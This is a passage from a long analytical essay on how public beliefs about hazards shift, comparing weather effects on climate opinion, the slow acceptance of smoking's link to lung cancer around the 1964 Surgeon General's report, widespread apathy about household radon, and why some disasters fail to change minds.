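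Hansen's two appearances are useful to compare because he gave much the same message in different weather. Heat clearly helped get the story into the papers, but bad weather alone had not kept climate in the news before. A run of it in the early 1970s prompted talk of a climate catastrophe, and public interest then faded. By 1988 scientists were more worried, and the ozone hole, acid rain and "nuclear winter" (the theory that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the planet) had accustomed people to the idea that humans could damage the atmosphere. In Germany, where physicists had issued a dramatic warning in 1986, coverage grew about fivefold between 1986 and 1990. The American drought may have contributed, but it can hardly have been the main cause.

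### Why weather makes a good test

The summer of 1988 affected the whole country, so there are no unaffected Americans to compare with the rest. Local weather events allow that comparison. The political scientists Egan and Mullin point out in *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (2012) that people usually don't encounter experiences at random. Parents who send their children to public schools, for example, may have had different politics from other parents to begin with. But a hot week affects a town's Democrats and Republicans alike, while a town two states away has a cool one.

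Researchers usually measure the temperature anomaly, which is the difference between a place's temperature and its long-term average for that time of year. They use it instead of raw temperature because hot and cool states, such as Arizona and Vermont, differ in many other ways that could affect beliefs.

Relying on weather stations also avoids the bias in people's own accounts of the weather. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion. In 27 of the 32 that used people's own reports, those who said they had experienced warming or extreme weather were more likely to believe in climate change or worry about it. But people who already worry about the climate are more likely to remember a summer as abnormally hot, so this link must partly reflect the effect of beliefs on what people report.

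Weather is still an imperfect natural experiment. One paper in the review, by Potoski and colleagues (2015), found that wealthier people were overrepresented in surveys taken in warm weather. People in the same county also experience similar weather, so 500 respondents in one hot county are closer to one observation than to 500. Disasters are less random than temperature. Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, cite evidence that richer and poorer Americans differ in how likely they are to go through a hurricane. Ordinary hot spells are therefore a better test than disasters.

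### Small effects that soon fade

Egan and Mullin matched Americans' survey answers to the temperature where they lived. For every 3.1°F above normal in the week before the interview, people became one percentage point more likely to agree that there was solid evidence of the earth getting warmer. A full heat wave had a larger effect, which they estimated at 5.0 to 5.9 points, according to PsyPost's *Local weather patterns affect beliefs about global warming*. But people interviewed 12 or more days after a heat wave were no more likely to believe in global warming than people who had not had one.

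This pattern would be strange if people were learning from the heat. One hot week in Ohio is very weak evidence about the planet's temperature over decades, and that evidence should be nearly as strong two weeks later as it was on the first day. Availability is a better explanation, because hot days come to mind more easily when it is hot. An experiment by Druckman and Shafranek (2016), also in the review, supports this. The temperature on the day of the survey was related to belief in global warming and worry about it, except among participants first prompted to think about temperatures over a longer period.

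Other researchers have looked at disasters, longer periods and votes. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016) compared Americans' concern about climate change with the extreme weather they had recently experienced. Bergquist and Warshaw (2019) combined many polls to estimate climate concern in each state. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) examined how Californians who lived near recent wildfires voted on environmental ballot measures. *Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) used a household panel in Britain to compare people interviewed at different times around spells of extreme heat.

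| Study | People and period | Outcome | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Mullin | US survey respondents | Belief in warming | 1 point per 3.1°F; 5 to 6 points after a heat wave | Gone after 12 days |
| Konisky and colleagues | US survey respondents | Concern | A positive relationship with extreme weather | Recent events only |
| Bergquist and Warshaw | About 350,000 US survey responses, 1999–2017 | Concern, by state | A small rise with warmer yearly averages | Follows the temperature from year to year |
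| Hazlett and Mildenberger | California voters | Votes for climate measures | 5 to 6 points within 5 km of a fire; near zero beyond 15 km | Recent fires only |
| Visconti and Young | US panel, 2010–2014 | Belief and support for action, combined | 0.08 on a five-point scale after fires; none after floods, hurricanes or storms | Gone a year later |
| Sansone | UK panel | Concern | About 3% of the average level after extreme heat | Gone in 2 to 3 months |

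Even the positive results are fragile. In Visconti and Young's panel, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of fires runs from 0.002 to 0.155, which barely excludes zero. They tested four kinds of disaster, and even if none had an effect, there would be a nearly one in five chance that at least one would look significant. Their survey also asked about belief in climate change and support for action in a single question, so it is unclear which of the two the fires affected.

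The Californian result is the largest for any disaster, and it is based on actual votes. But the fires increased support only in Democratic areas. Probably many voters there already accepted climate change and the fires made it more pressing for them, which would be a change in salience more than in belief. Disasters may also make the issue more pressing in places with more to lose. *Experience and Self-Interest* (2026), which combines surveys of 148,712 people in 137 countries with repeated interviews of 9,500 Americans, argues that climate shocks affect concern and policy support more in places that are more vulnerable to warming.

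Researchers also disagree about which weather matters. In an earlier draft, Bergquist and Warshaw found that average temperature affected a state's concern about climate change, but yearly changes in drought, wildfires and rainfall did not. Elbourne (2025), by contrast, reports that extreme weather affected Americans' beliefs more than long-term changes in temperature did. Deryugina (2013) found no effect from temperatures over a day to two weeks, although Egan and Mullin found one in that range. Deryugina did find an effect over periods of a month to a year, but only among conservatives.

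Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers and found some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme weather on opinions about climate change, but the studies measured both weather and opinion in too many different ways to compare easily. Studies that followed opinion over time gave some of the weakest support. Month-to-month temperature anomalies did not predict changes in Americans' opinions between 2008 and 2011, and they had minimal effects in a larger panel between 2010 and 2014. Since 52 of the 73 papers covered only the United States, where the subject is unusually partisan, the effects might be bigger elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that heat and dry spells raised both environmental concern and votes for Green parties in Europe.

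Politicians do not seem to respond much either. Wappenhans and colleagues (2024) found that extreme weather did not make European parties pay more attention to the environment. In a Niskanen Center discussion, the political scientist Sam Rowan reported that temperature shocks and disasters do not appear to lead to climate reforms at any level of government anywhere in the world. Under Birkland's theory of focusing events, one would expect at least some response. Perhaps a flood mostly draws attention to flooding, and therefore to levees and relief money, rather than to climate change.

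### Connecting the weather with the climate

A heat wave can persuade people that the climate is changing only if they think climate change makes heat waves more likely. Bayes' rule expresses this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the heat wave if the climate has warmed divided by its probability if it has not. Suppose a severe heat wave has a 30% chance of striking a city in any summer if the climate has warmed and a 10% chance if it has not, so the ratio is 3. Someone who accepts those figures and is 50% sure that the climate is changing should become 75% sure after the heat wave. Someone who thinks heat waves are equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should stay at 50%. With a ratio of 3, a person who was already 95% sure should rise only to 98%, so a poll would have little change to detect.

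People can interpret the same weather in different ways. McCright and colleagues (2014) found that Americans noticed when a winter was warmer than usual, but whether they attributed the warmth to global warming depended on their politics and existing beliefs about the climate, not on the actual temperature. In Britain, Capstick and Pidgeon (2014) found that about three times as many people saw a spell of unusual cold as evidence for climate change as saw it as evidence against it. In New Hampshire, the temperature around the day of the interview affected beliefs mostly among political independents, who may have had the least settled views.

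The largest study of attribution (blaming extreme weather on climate change) is *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how much climate change had worsened six kinds of extreme weather in their country and how strongly they supported five climate policies. They also modeled the share of each country's population exposed to droughts, heat waves, floods and other hazards in recent decades.

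People who more strongly linked extreme weather to climate change also supported climate policies more strongly. Exposure to five of the seven hazards did not predict support. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in countries more exposed to heavy rain, but both relationships disappeared once Cologna and colleagues adjusted for each country's size and general belief in climate change.

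This contrast may partly reflect how the study measured exposure and attribution. The survey was anonymous, so Cologna and colleagues knew how exposed each country was, but not which respondents had been through a flood or a fire. That left them with one data point per country, the same weakness that affected comparisons of countries after Fukushima. They measured attribution for each respondent, in the same questionnaire as policy support. People who take climate change seriously will tend both to blame it for storms and to favor policies to address it, so the two answers may largely reflect one attitude.

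A better test is to change what people think causes extreme weather and see what else changes. Experimenters have tried this with short messages about how climate change affected the extreme weather of 2023. The messages made participants about five percentage points more likely to see the link and increased their worry about climate change, but had limited effect on their support for policies.

Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, used a better measure of exposure. They matched 1,451 American Democrats and Republicans to official records of extreme weather in their counties over the previous 30 days. Participants then chose repeatedly between options with different bonuses for themselves and different amounts of carbon emissions. The emissions were real because the researchers traded emission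 certificates according to the choices. Each figure stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could measure how long people looked at the emissions and at the bonuses.

Democrats spent relatively more time on carbon and had about twice the odds of choosing the climate-friendly option. People who blamed extreme weather on climate change also paid more attention to carbon, after accounting for party. Recent exposure to extreme weather made no difference by itself and did not change the gap between the parties.

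Exposure did seem to matter for some people, but not those one would expect. Participants from recently affected counties paid more attention to carbon than those from other counties if they saw little connection between extreme weather and climate change, but less if they saw a strong one. Cologna and colleagues found a similar pattern for droughts, floods and wildfires, with exposure going with higher policy support mainly among people who only weakly linked such events to climate change. They found the reverse for heat waves and tropical cyclones. In a British study of flood victims, Ogunbode and colleagues (2019) found that the experience led to climate-friendly responses only when people blamed the flood on climate change.

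These results don't fit together well. One possible reason is that people who link the weather to climate change are mostly convinced already, like the person in the example who was 95% sure, so another flood does little to change their beliefs. That could explain why exposure would have no effect on them, but not why they would pay less attention to carbon. People who make this link are clearly more concerned about the climate, but researchers have yet to show that making it causes people to change their minds after extreme weather.

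### How much of the long-run trend could weather explain?

Belief in climate change in the United States has mostly gone up and down over the past two decades. It should have risen if extreme weather had been convincing people. Stanford University and Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, have asked Americans since the 1990s whether the earth has probably been warming over the past 100 years. The American Nuclear Society reports that 85% said yes in 2006 and 2007, 69% in 2015, 83% in 2020 and 75% in 2024. The pollsters were most struck by how little the results had changed overall, despite the storms, wildfires and cold snaps that made headlines.

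*Climate Change in the American Mind* (Ballew, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2019) describes a second survey series, which Yale and George Mason universities have run since 2008. The share of Americans who think global warming is happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in early 2010, and was back to about 70% by 2018.

Egan and Mullin's figures allow a rough estimate of what weather could contribute to such changes. Suppose that Americans now go through four more heat waves a year than they used to, and that each raises belief by 5.5 points for a full 12 days. Averaged over the year, that adds

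$$4 \times 5.5 \times \frac{12}{365} \approx 0.7 \text{ points.}$$

If we also assume that the country has warmed by 2°F and that people still judge each week by the old normal, that adds about 0.6 points, at one point per 3.1°F. Both assumptions probably overstate the effect of weather, yet the total is less than 1.5 points. By comparison, the Stanford series has varied over a range of 16 points, and the Yale series fell by 14 points in little more than a year.

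Weather also can't explain why belief was lower in 2024 than in 2007, since the world had grown hotter. The sharpest falls seem to have had political and economic causes. In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins describe how Americans' worry about climate change grew in 2006 and early 2007, then dropped steeply in 2008 as Congress debated climate legislation. The financial crisis that year may also have given many people more urgent worries.

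Comparisons between states show that temperature had a modest effect on concern about climate change. The best evidence for a larger effect is Bergquist and Warshaw's finding that national concern has risen and fallen with national temperature, with peaks in 2000 and 2017. State comparisons are a better guide because they remove whatever affected the whole country, and many things can rise and fall together over eighteen years. Gallup found that worry about the ozone layer and air pollution was also unusually high in 2000, and a warm year is no reason to worry more about ozone. Bergquist and Warshaw think further warming will probably increase concern but is unlikely to produce a consensus by itself.

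In the Stanford series, the share of Americans who say climate change is very important to them personally rose from 9% in 1997 to 26% in 2020, then fell to 21% in 2024. Weather may have contributed to the overall rise, and so may two decades of campaigning and the replacement of older generations by younger ones. Most of the weather research is about belief or worry, so it provides little evidence on how people come to care this much about an issue.

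People give weather far more credit when asked about their own beliefs. The Sightline Institute describes a survey of Americans who accepted global warming. Asked for their main reason, 24% cited warmer temperatures, 24% cited extreme weather, and 8% cited scientific research. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, as the Dutch panel on Chernobyl showed. Someone convinced by years of news coverage might well cite last summer when a pollster asks, because last summer is easier to remember.

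### When hot summers accumulate

So far, each heat wave has counted as a separate event. But a climate that is warming produces more and more of them, and a long run of hot summers is gradual accumulation in the plainest sense. In the example above, a severe heat wave had a likelihood ratio of 3. A summer without one is weak evidence the other way, with a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If a city has six severe heat waves in twenty summers, the combined ratio is

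$$3^6 \times 0.78^{14} \approx 22,$$

which would take an undecided person from 50% to about 96%. No single summer would have settled the matter, and a survey that compared people before and after any one of the heat waves would have found only a small part of the change. The short-lived effects in most of the research could therefore coexist with a slow, lasting one that those studies would miss.

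There is some evidence that local heat affects what people believe about climate change. *Science, Scientists, and Local Weather*, which uses a 2009 national survey, found that Americans' views on global warming were related to the long-term trend in summer temperatures where they lived. Kaufmann and colleagues (2017) found that belief in global warming was more common in counties where record highs had outnumbered record lows by a wider margin over the years. *Record breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports that each record-breaking day in an American county in 2022 made residents more likely to say that excessive heat was getting worse, even after accounting for how hot it had been. Sixteen such days made about as much difference as being an average Democrat rather than an independent. People can't feel that a day has broken a record, so they presumably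 heard about it from forecasters or the news.

Most of this research compares different places, and the places that have warmed fastest may always have differed politically from the rest. Studies that follow the same people over time avoid this problem, but their results are less encouraging. In the British panel, one spell of extreme heat raised concern for two or three months, but Sansone found that several years of unusual temperatures lowered it.

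A likely reason is that people get used to the warming. The calculation for the city assumes that residents remember twenty summers and compare them with a fixed idea of normal. If their idea of normal shifts as the weather warms, each hot summer seems less remarkable than the last. In one survey, Floridians could not detect a five-year rise in local temperature. Warming can also make the weather more pleasant. Egan and Mullin reported in 2016 that this had happened for most Americans, because winters had become much milder while summers had not become markedly more uncomfortable.

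Climatologists keep records that show when a summer is unusual, which personal memory can miss. They can also now estimate how much warming raised the odds of a particular heat wave, which Hansen could not do for the drought of 1988. For someone who follows that work, a heat wave today is stronger evidence of climate change than the same weather would have been then. How much a single event persuades people therefore depends partly on whether they already accept the slow evidence.

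## Have people come to accept a hazard without a shock?

Americans came to accept the danger of smoking without a sudden disaster. Smokers die one at a time, usually decades after their first cigarette, yet the share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from 39% in 1954 to 94% in 1990. Only about a sixth of that rise came around the time of the best-known publicity, the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Slow evidence does not always work this well. Household radon also causes lung cancer, but most Americans have never tested their homes for it.

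### Why people doubted the evidence on smoking

In 1950, Wynder and Graham in the United States and Doll and Hill in Britain published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Early studies of this kind showed that people with lung cancer were far more likely to smoke than people without it. Such comparisons can mislead if patients remember their habits differently from healthy people, so researchers also followed healthy smokers and nonsmokers to see who died. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* reports that smoking 35 cigarettes a day multiplied the risk of dying from lung cancer by 40. Other scientists produced tumors by painting tar on the skin of mice and rabbits, and found cancer-causing chemicals in the smoke. These methods have different weaknesses, so they were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. By 1954, scientists considered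 the link proven.

The news reached the public quickly. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects decades of polls. In June 1954, 90% of Americans said they had heard or read that cigarettes may cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it, so most people who doubted the link had heard of it. Three years later, 77% had heard of a new report by the American Cancer Society, a share that George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals".

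Cigarette companies worked to keep those doubts alive. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the six major American manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, which offered lucrative work to scientists willing to question the evidence. This strategy made sense because doubt about the whole field weakened every study at once, so the companies did not have to refute each one. It is hard to tell how much the campaign delayed acceptance, since many people had their own reasons to resist, and about 45% of adults smoked in 1954.

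### How much of the rise came around 1964?

Gallup asked Americans many times whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. The table uses figures from Duch and colleagues, which in some years differ from Gallup's own by two or three percentage points. The remaining respondents answered neither yes nor no.

| Date | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% | 29% |
| June 1954 | 39% | 28% |
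| June–July 1957 | 50% | 24% |
| November–December 1957 | 47% | 32% |
| July 1958 | 44% | 30% |
| June 1959 | 55% | 22% |
| May 1960 | 50% | 28% |
| June 1961 | 50% | 27% |
| June 1962 | 47% | 24% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 22% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% |
| July 1969 | 67% | 12% |
| May 1971 | 71% | 16% |
| April 1972 | 71% | 13% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 11% |
| June 1981 | 83% | 10% |
| June 1987 | 87% | 7% |
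| July 1990 | 94% | 3% |

Belief rose by 55 points in total. Only 9 of those points, or 16%, came between the last poll before the Surgeon General's report of January 1964 and the first poll after it. The earlier poll, from July 1963, may have been slightly high by chance. If the rise is measured from the average of the four polls before the report (50%), it was 12 points, or 22% of the total.

The other peak in publicity came in mid-1957, when the American Cancer Society published its report and Surgeon General Leroy Burney declared that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Belief was 11 points higher than in 1954, but more than half of that gain had disappeared a year later. Even if publicity caused all 11 points, the two peaks together would account for 20 of the 55 points. Belief rose by only 3 points between mid-1957 and July 1963, and by 32 points after March 1964,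 at an average of 1.2 points a year. Polls in this last period were sometimes five or six years apart, so they could have missed smaller jumps.

The 1964 jump seems to have lasted better than the one in 1957, since belief had risen another 5 points when Gallup next asked in 1969. But people's conviction may have weakened for a while. In federal surveys, the share who strongly agreed that smoking is harmful fell from 57% in late 1964 to 50% in 1966, then rose to 70% in 1970.

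Some accounts give the report more credit than these figures support. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* illustrates the report's impact with a rise in belief from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The 44% is the lowest figure after 1957, and Gallup found at most 70% in 1969. Marist Poll writes that public perception "shifted almost overnight" and cites a poll from January 1965 in which 62% supported warning labels. The poll measured support for a policy, and a single poll cannot show a change over time.

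Canada provides a rough comparison, because Gallup asked a similar question there. In 1954, 38% of Canadians believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and in June 1963, 54% did, almost the same as in the United States. By mid-1971 the figure was 71% in the United States and 58% in Canada. The Canadian samples had only about 700 people, so the true gap could easily be several points larger or smaller. Still, the gap suggests that the American report and the measures that followed had a bigger effect than the immediate jump of 9 points. Other surveys put belief among Canadian adults above 80% by about 1980, and Duch and colleagues emphasize how similar the two countries' trends were over the whole period. The report probably brought acceptance forward by some years in the United States, but Canadians later became about as convinced.

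### An event made from old evidence

The 1964 report had the effect of a sudden event, partly because officials planned it that way. The National Library of Medicine describes how Surgeon General Luther Terry invited medical organizations, government agencies and the tobacco industry's lobby group to nominate members for an expert committee. Anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking was ineligible. The ten members spent over a year reviewing more than 7,000 articles with the help of over 150 consultants. According to the CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, they concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men and a probable cause in women. Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and get the most coverage in the Sunday papers. He later said it had "hit the country like a bombshell".

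The release meets every part of the definition of a focusing event, even though the 7,000 articles were already available and smoking had not become more dangerous. The committee had turned gradually accumulated evidence into an event. The Ozone Trends Panel's 1988 report was the same kind of event.

Planned events such as the 1964 Surgeon General's report on smoking complicate the contrast between sudden events and slow evidence. The report would have told a scientist who had read the literature little, but everyone else learned that ten experts with no prior position, chosen through a process open to the tobacco industry, had examined the evidence and agreed. That could lead people who had suspected the researchers of bias to give more weight to years of earlier findings. A committee could not have had the same effect in 1950, however good its publicity, because most of the studies had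 not been done yet.

Burney had reached much the same conclusion in 1957, but public belief in it faded afterwards. Terry's report may have had a more lasting effect because his committee was independent, or because warning labels, an advertising ban and further official reports followed it. With only these two cases to compare, we can't tell which mattered more.

### What kept belief rising

In 1965 Congress required a health warning on every cigarette pack, so someone who smoked a pack a day would have handled a new warning every day. The labels at least reminded people of what they had already heard. In 1999, 45 years after Gallup first asked the question, 85% of Americans said they had recently heard or read that smoking may cause lung cancer.

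People also heard the message from a growing number of sources. The American Medical Association officially called smoking a serious health hazard in 1964. Doctors who smoked may have undermined their own advice at first, because their habit gave patients less reason to fear cigarettes. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* describes how doctors gave up smoking between 1949 and 1984. Many people also had examples in their own families, even though there was no single disaster. By 1999, 45% of Americans said that smoking had caused serious health problems in their family.

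The clearest gradual rise in the smoking polls is in the belief that secondhand smoke is harmful. The polling firm Roper asked roughly 2,500 Americans every two years whether smoking endangers nonsmokers' health. The share who said yes was 46% in 1974, 52% in 1976, 58% in 1978 and 1980, 65% in 1982 and 68% in 1984. The largest increase between consecutive polls was 7 points, out of a total rise of 22.

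Smoking rules became stricter over the same years. Blizzard notes in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* that airlines had to provide nonsmoking sections from 1973, the year Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in public places. Such rules probably both followed beliefs and strengthened them. People who thought smoke harmed others wanted restrictions, and a person who has to go outside to smoke is regularly reminded that others consider it harmful. Gallup found that support for a complete ban on smoking in restaurants rose from 17% in 1987 to 40% in 1999.

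People's behavior changed much later than their beliefs. Between 1954 and 1972, belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose by 32 percentage points, while the share of adults who smoked stayed between 40% and 45%. The smoking rate then fell to about 28% by 1989. Blizzard suggests that restrictions on advertising and on where people could smoke may have done more to reduce smoking than education about its risks. Habits also change from one generation to the next. In Gallup's 1999 poll, 71% of smokers had started by the age of 18, so if fewer teenagers start, smoking will decline even if no adult quits.

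### How generations can change opinion without anyone changing their mind

Cohort replacement can change beliefs. In an invented example, a country always has 1,000 adults, and over twenty years 300 of them die and 300 young people become adults.

| Group | People | Believe at the start | Believe after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults throughout | 700 | 380 | 450 |
| Died during the 20 years | 300 | 120 | – |
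| Became adults during the 20 years | 300 | – | 250 |
| All adults at the time | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 700 (70%) |

Polls would show belief rising by 20 points. Among people who were adults throughout, believers increased by 70, which accounts for 7 points. The other 13 points arose because 250 believers came of age and only 120 died. More generally, if $r$ is the share of adults who die and make way for new ones,

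$$\text{change in belief} = (1-r)(s_1 - s_0) + r(n - d)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the shares of continuing adults who believe at the start and end, $d$ is the share among those who die, and $n$ is the share among new adults.

Cohort replacement cannot explain the whole rise in the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. Many older people must also have changed their minds. People who were already adults in 1954 made up roughly 30% of American adults by 1990. Even if every younger adult held the belief, they would account for only 70 of the 94 percentage points. The other 24 must have come from the older group, so at least 80% of that group held the belief, about twice the national figure in 1954. Some of the difference could be survival, since people who believed the warnings and stopped smoking probably lived longer, but this is unlikely to account for a doubling.

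The jump in 1964 must also have come from people changing their minds, because replacement is far too slow to raise belief by 9 points in eight months.

### How rarely adults change their views

Research on other opinions suggests that a change like this is unusual. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied Americans who answered the General Social Survey three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They wanted to separate lasting changes of mind from temporary ones and from careless answers. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's three answers to a question, their model predicts the third from the other two:

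$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\phi\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\, y_1]$$

If people's answers only vary around a settled view, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and $\phi$ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and $\phi$ rises towards 1.

One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257 should have repeated their new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, about 18 more. Less than 1% of the sample therefore showed signs of a lasting change.

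Surveys suggest that people rarely change their views for good. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions and measures and found no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of them. On most of the rest, fewer than 1% of people seemed to make a lasting change over two years. People under 30 did so more often on some questions, and views on gay rights were an exception at all ages. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analyzed the same surveys again in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. A model of settled views fitted the data better in 71% of cases, and a model of lasting change did in 16%. Vaisey and Kiley suggest that lasting changes seem to occur only with major public events.

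That is weaker support than it might seem for the view that only events change minds. If nearly everyone moves in the same direction, the model absorbs the shift into $\alpha$ and does not count it as lasting change, so it would tend to miss a general rise in belief, such as the one about smoking. The survey also asks mainly about politics, values and habits, and people may find it easier to accept a fact about cancer than to revise their moral views. Four years is also a short period. *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)* draws on longer panels and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major transitions in their lives.

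Small changes in the same direction can also add up. If 1% of adults came to accept a hazard every two years, belief in it would rise by 18 points over 36 years. Older Americans' belief that smoking is harmful rose by roughly 40 points between 1954 and 1990, so they changed their minds at least twice as fast. Slow evidence can persuade adults with settled views, but the case against smoking was unusually strong and people kept hearing it for decades.

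### Why radon was different

The Washington Post's *Nuclear-plant alarms started concern* reports that research, mainly on miners, established the link between radon gas and cancer in the 1950s and 1960s. Ohio State University's *Living with elevated radon levels in your home isn't worth the risk* cites a federal estimate that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States.

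Unlike the danger of smoking, the danger of radon in homes was discovered dramatically. In December 1984 an engineer named Stanley Watras kept setting off the radiation alarms when he arrived for work at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant was still under construction, so inspectors tested his house. *Radon* (1986), an issue of the US Environmental Protection Agency's magazine *EPA Journal*, reports that the radon level was 675 times the limit that the state soon adopted. His family had to leave at once.

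People nearby took the discovery seriously. When Pennsylvania offered free tests to more than 40,000 households on the same rock formation, over half asked for one. A television reporter wrote in EPA Journal that the media elsewhere treated the discovery as a local problem. In neighboring New Jersey, Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz (1987, *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon*) used a statewide survey of 800 people and a smaller survey of residents at risk, and found that apathy was the most common response.

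Years of information campaigns made radon familiar without persuading many people to test for it. *Using the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) for Exposure Tracking* reports that 72% of people surveyed in Washington State had heard of radon in 1990 and 77% in 1993. Among those who had heard of it, the share whose homes had been tested rose only from 7% to 9%. In 1990 another 7% said that someone in their household planned to test within a year. If all of them had, the share tested would have roughly doubled by 1991. In a 2024 national survey, reported in the Ohio State University Comprehensive Cancer Center's *Colorless, odorless gas likely linked to alarming rise in non-smoking lung cancer*, 75% of Americans said they had not tested their homes for radon and 55% were not concerned about it.

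This contrast with smoking is partly between beliefs and behavior, since many smokers also accepted the danger long before they quit. Someone can also believe that radon causes cancer without thinking that their own house has much of it. That doubt is often reasonable. The house next door to the Watras family had normal levels, so even a neighbor's result is a poor guide to the level in one's own home. Evidence about cigarettes applied to every smoker, while evidence about radon mainly gives a homeowner a reason to test. People can respond sensibly to a test result, as the households in Maine did, but they must first care enough to get one.

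Radon's victims are also hard to recognize. The federal government estimates that radon kills 21,000 people a year and that about 18,000 of them are current or former smokers, so their families are likely to blame cigarettes. *Radon Risk and Remediation* notes that few people can recall anyone who died from radon, which makes the danger easy to dismiss.

There is also no company to blame for natural radon. An official writing in EPA Journal called radon "a blameless risk". A dispute in New Jersey suggests how much this matters. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy a New Industry Emerges* describes residents who ignored natural radon in their basements but threatened civil disobedience when the state tried to dump soil that gave off the same gas. The state planned to bring the soil, which came from an old paint factory, to a quarry near the town of Vernon.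 Residents could object to the state's plan, but nobody had decided to put radon under their houses.

Radon also had no real equivalent of the habits and rules that reinforced beliefs about smoking. Houses don't carry warning labels, and neighbors have no reason to complain about gas in someone else's basement. Homeowners may even help hide the problem. After a Washington television station reported high levels in local homes, most callers were more worried about property values than their health. One woman wanted to warn everyone about the new houses on her street, then asked the station to keep her story quiet because a contractor had offered to fix her home if she stopped talking to journalists.

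For many people in Ohio, radon comes up only when they buy a house, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *In radon's ground zero, leaders have failed to protect Ohioans*. A buyer has more reason to test than an owner does, because a buyer can use a high reading to negotiate a lower price, while an owner would have to pay for the repair.

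## Why do some disasters leave public beliefs where they were?

Radon became news through a dramatic discovery in one family's house, yet most Americans have never tested for it. Many other shocking events have also left public beliefs largely unchanged. An event seems more likely to change minds when it fits an explanation people already have, when organized groups are ready to say what it means, and when there is someone to blame. It also helps if the harm looks likely to happen again, no other crisis is competing for attention, and people don't interpret the event along party lines.

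The evidence for these conditions is uneven. An experiment and many polls provide fairly good evidence that blame and party loyalty play a role. Much of the other evidence comes from research on governments, which can change policy without public beliefs changing.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

Birkland compared four kinds of disaster to see why some strengthen groups that want change and others don't, as summarized in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005), a student paper from MIT. He argues that sudden events help these groups because attention to a problem tends to make people more critical of current policy. Those in power also have less time to present the event favorably, and the groups find it easier to organize.

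| Disaster | Who was ready to act | What followed, in Birkland's account |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | A broad, cohesive coalition for earthquake safety | Debate about limiting damage from the next one |
| Hurricane | A weaker coalition | Debate about relief for the victims |
| Oil spill | Groups that already wanted stricter rules | A visible spill gave them powerful images and more bargaining power |
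| Nuclear accident | A strong anti-nuclear movement | Three Mile Island became a rallying cry, with little effect on policy |

Earthquakes and hurricanes are the most useful comparison because people tend to regard both as acts of God. The main difference was that earthquakes had organized advocates who could connect the last disaster to the next one. Hurricanes had no such advocates, so people mostly saw a hurricane as a reason to help its victims.

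Oil policy depended heavily on events. DeLeo and colleagues credit the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 with ending a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland's conclusion about Three Mile Island seems too strong, because American regulators tightened their rules on operator training and emergency planning after the accident. But opponents of nuclear power had already been making their case for years, so the accident probably gave them fewer new arguments.

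Organized groups can also offset each other's influence. School shootings attract enormous attention but do not often change policy, and DeLeo and colleagues suggest this is because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

Birkland's comparison mainly covers what politicians discussed, so it is only indirect evidence about the public. Germany's reaction to Fukushima is more direct evidence. A long-established protest movement and an influential Green party were ready to explain what the accident meant for German reactors.

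### Blame and anger

After an accident, companies and their critics compete to explain it. Mowl describes how Exxon first blamed ice floes for the *Valdez* spill, then blamed the ship's captain, who it said had acted on his own. Environmental groups replied that Exxon had been negligent to let an incompetent captain control the ship. The airline ValuJet had ignored early safety warnings before one of its planes crashed. Its explanation convinced few people, and the company collapsed. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box recovered from a deadly food poisoning outbreak by recalling its meat and accepting some responsibility, while also blaming a supplier and weak federal guidelines.

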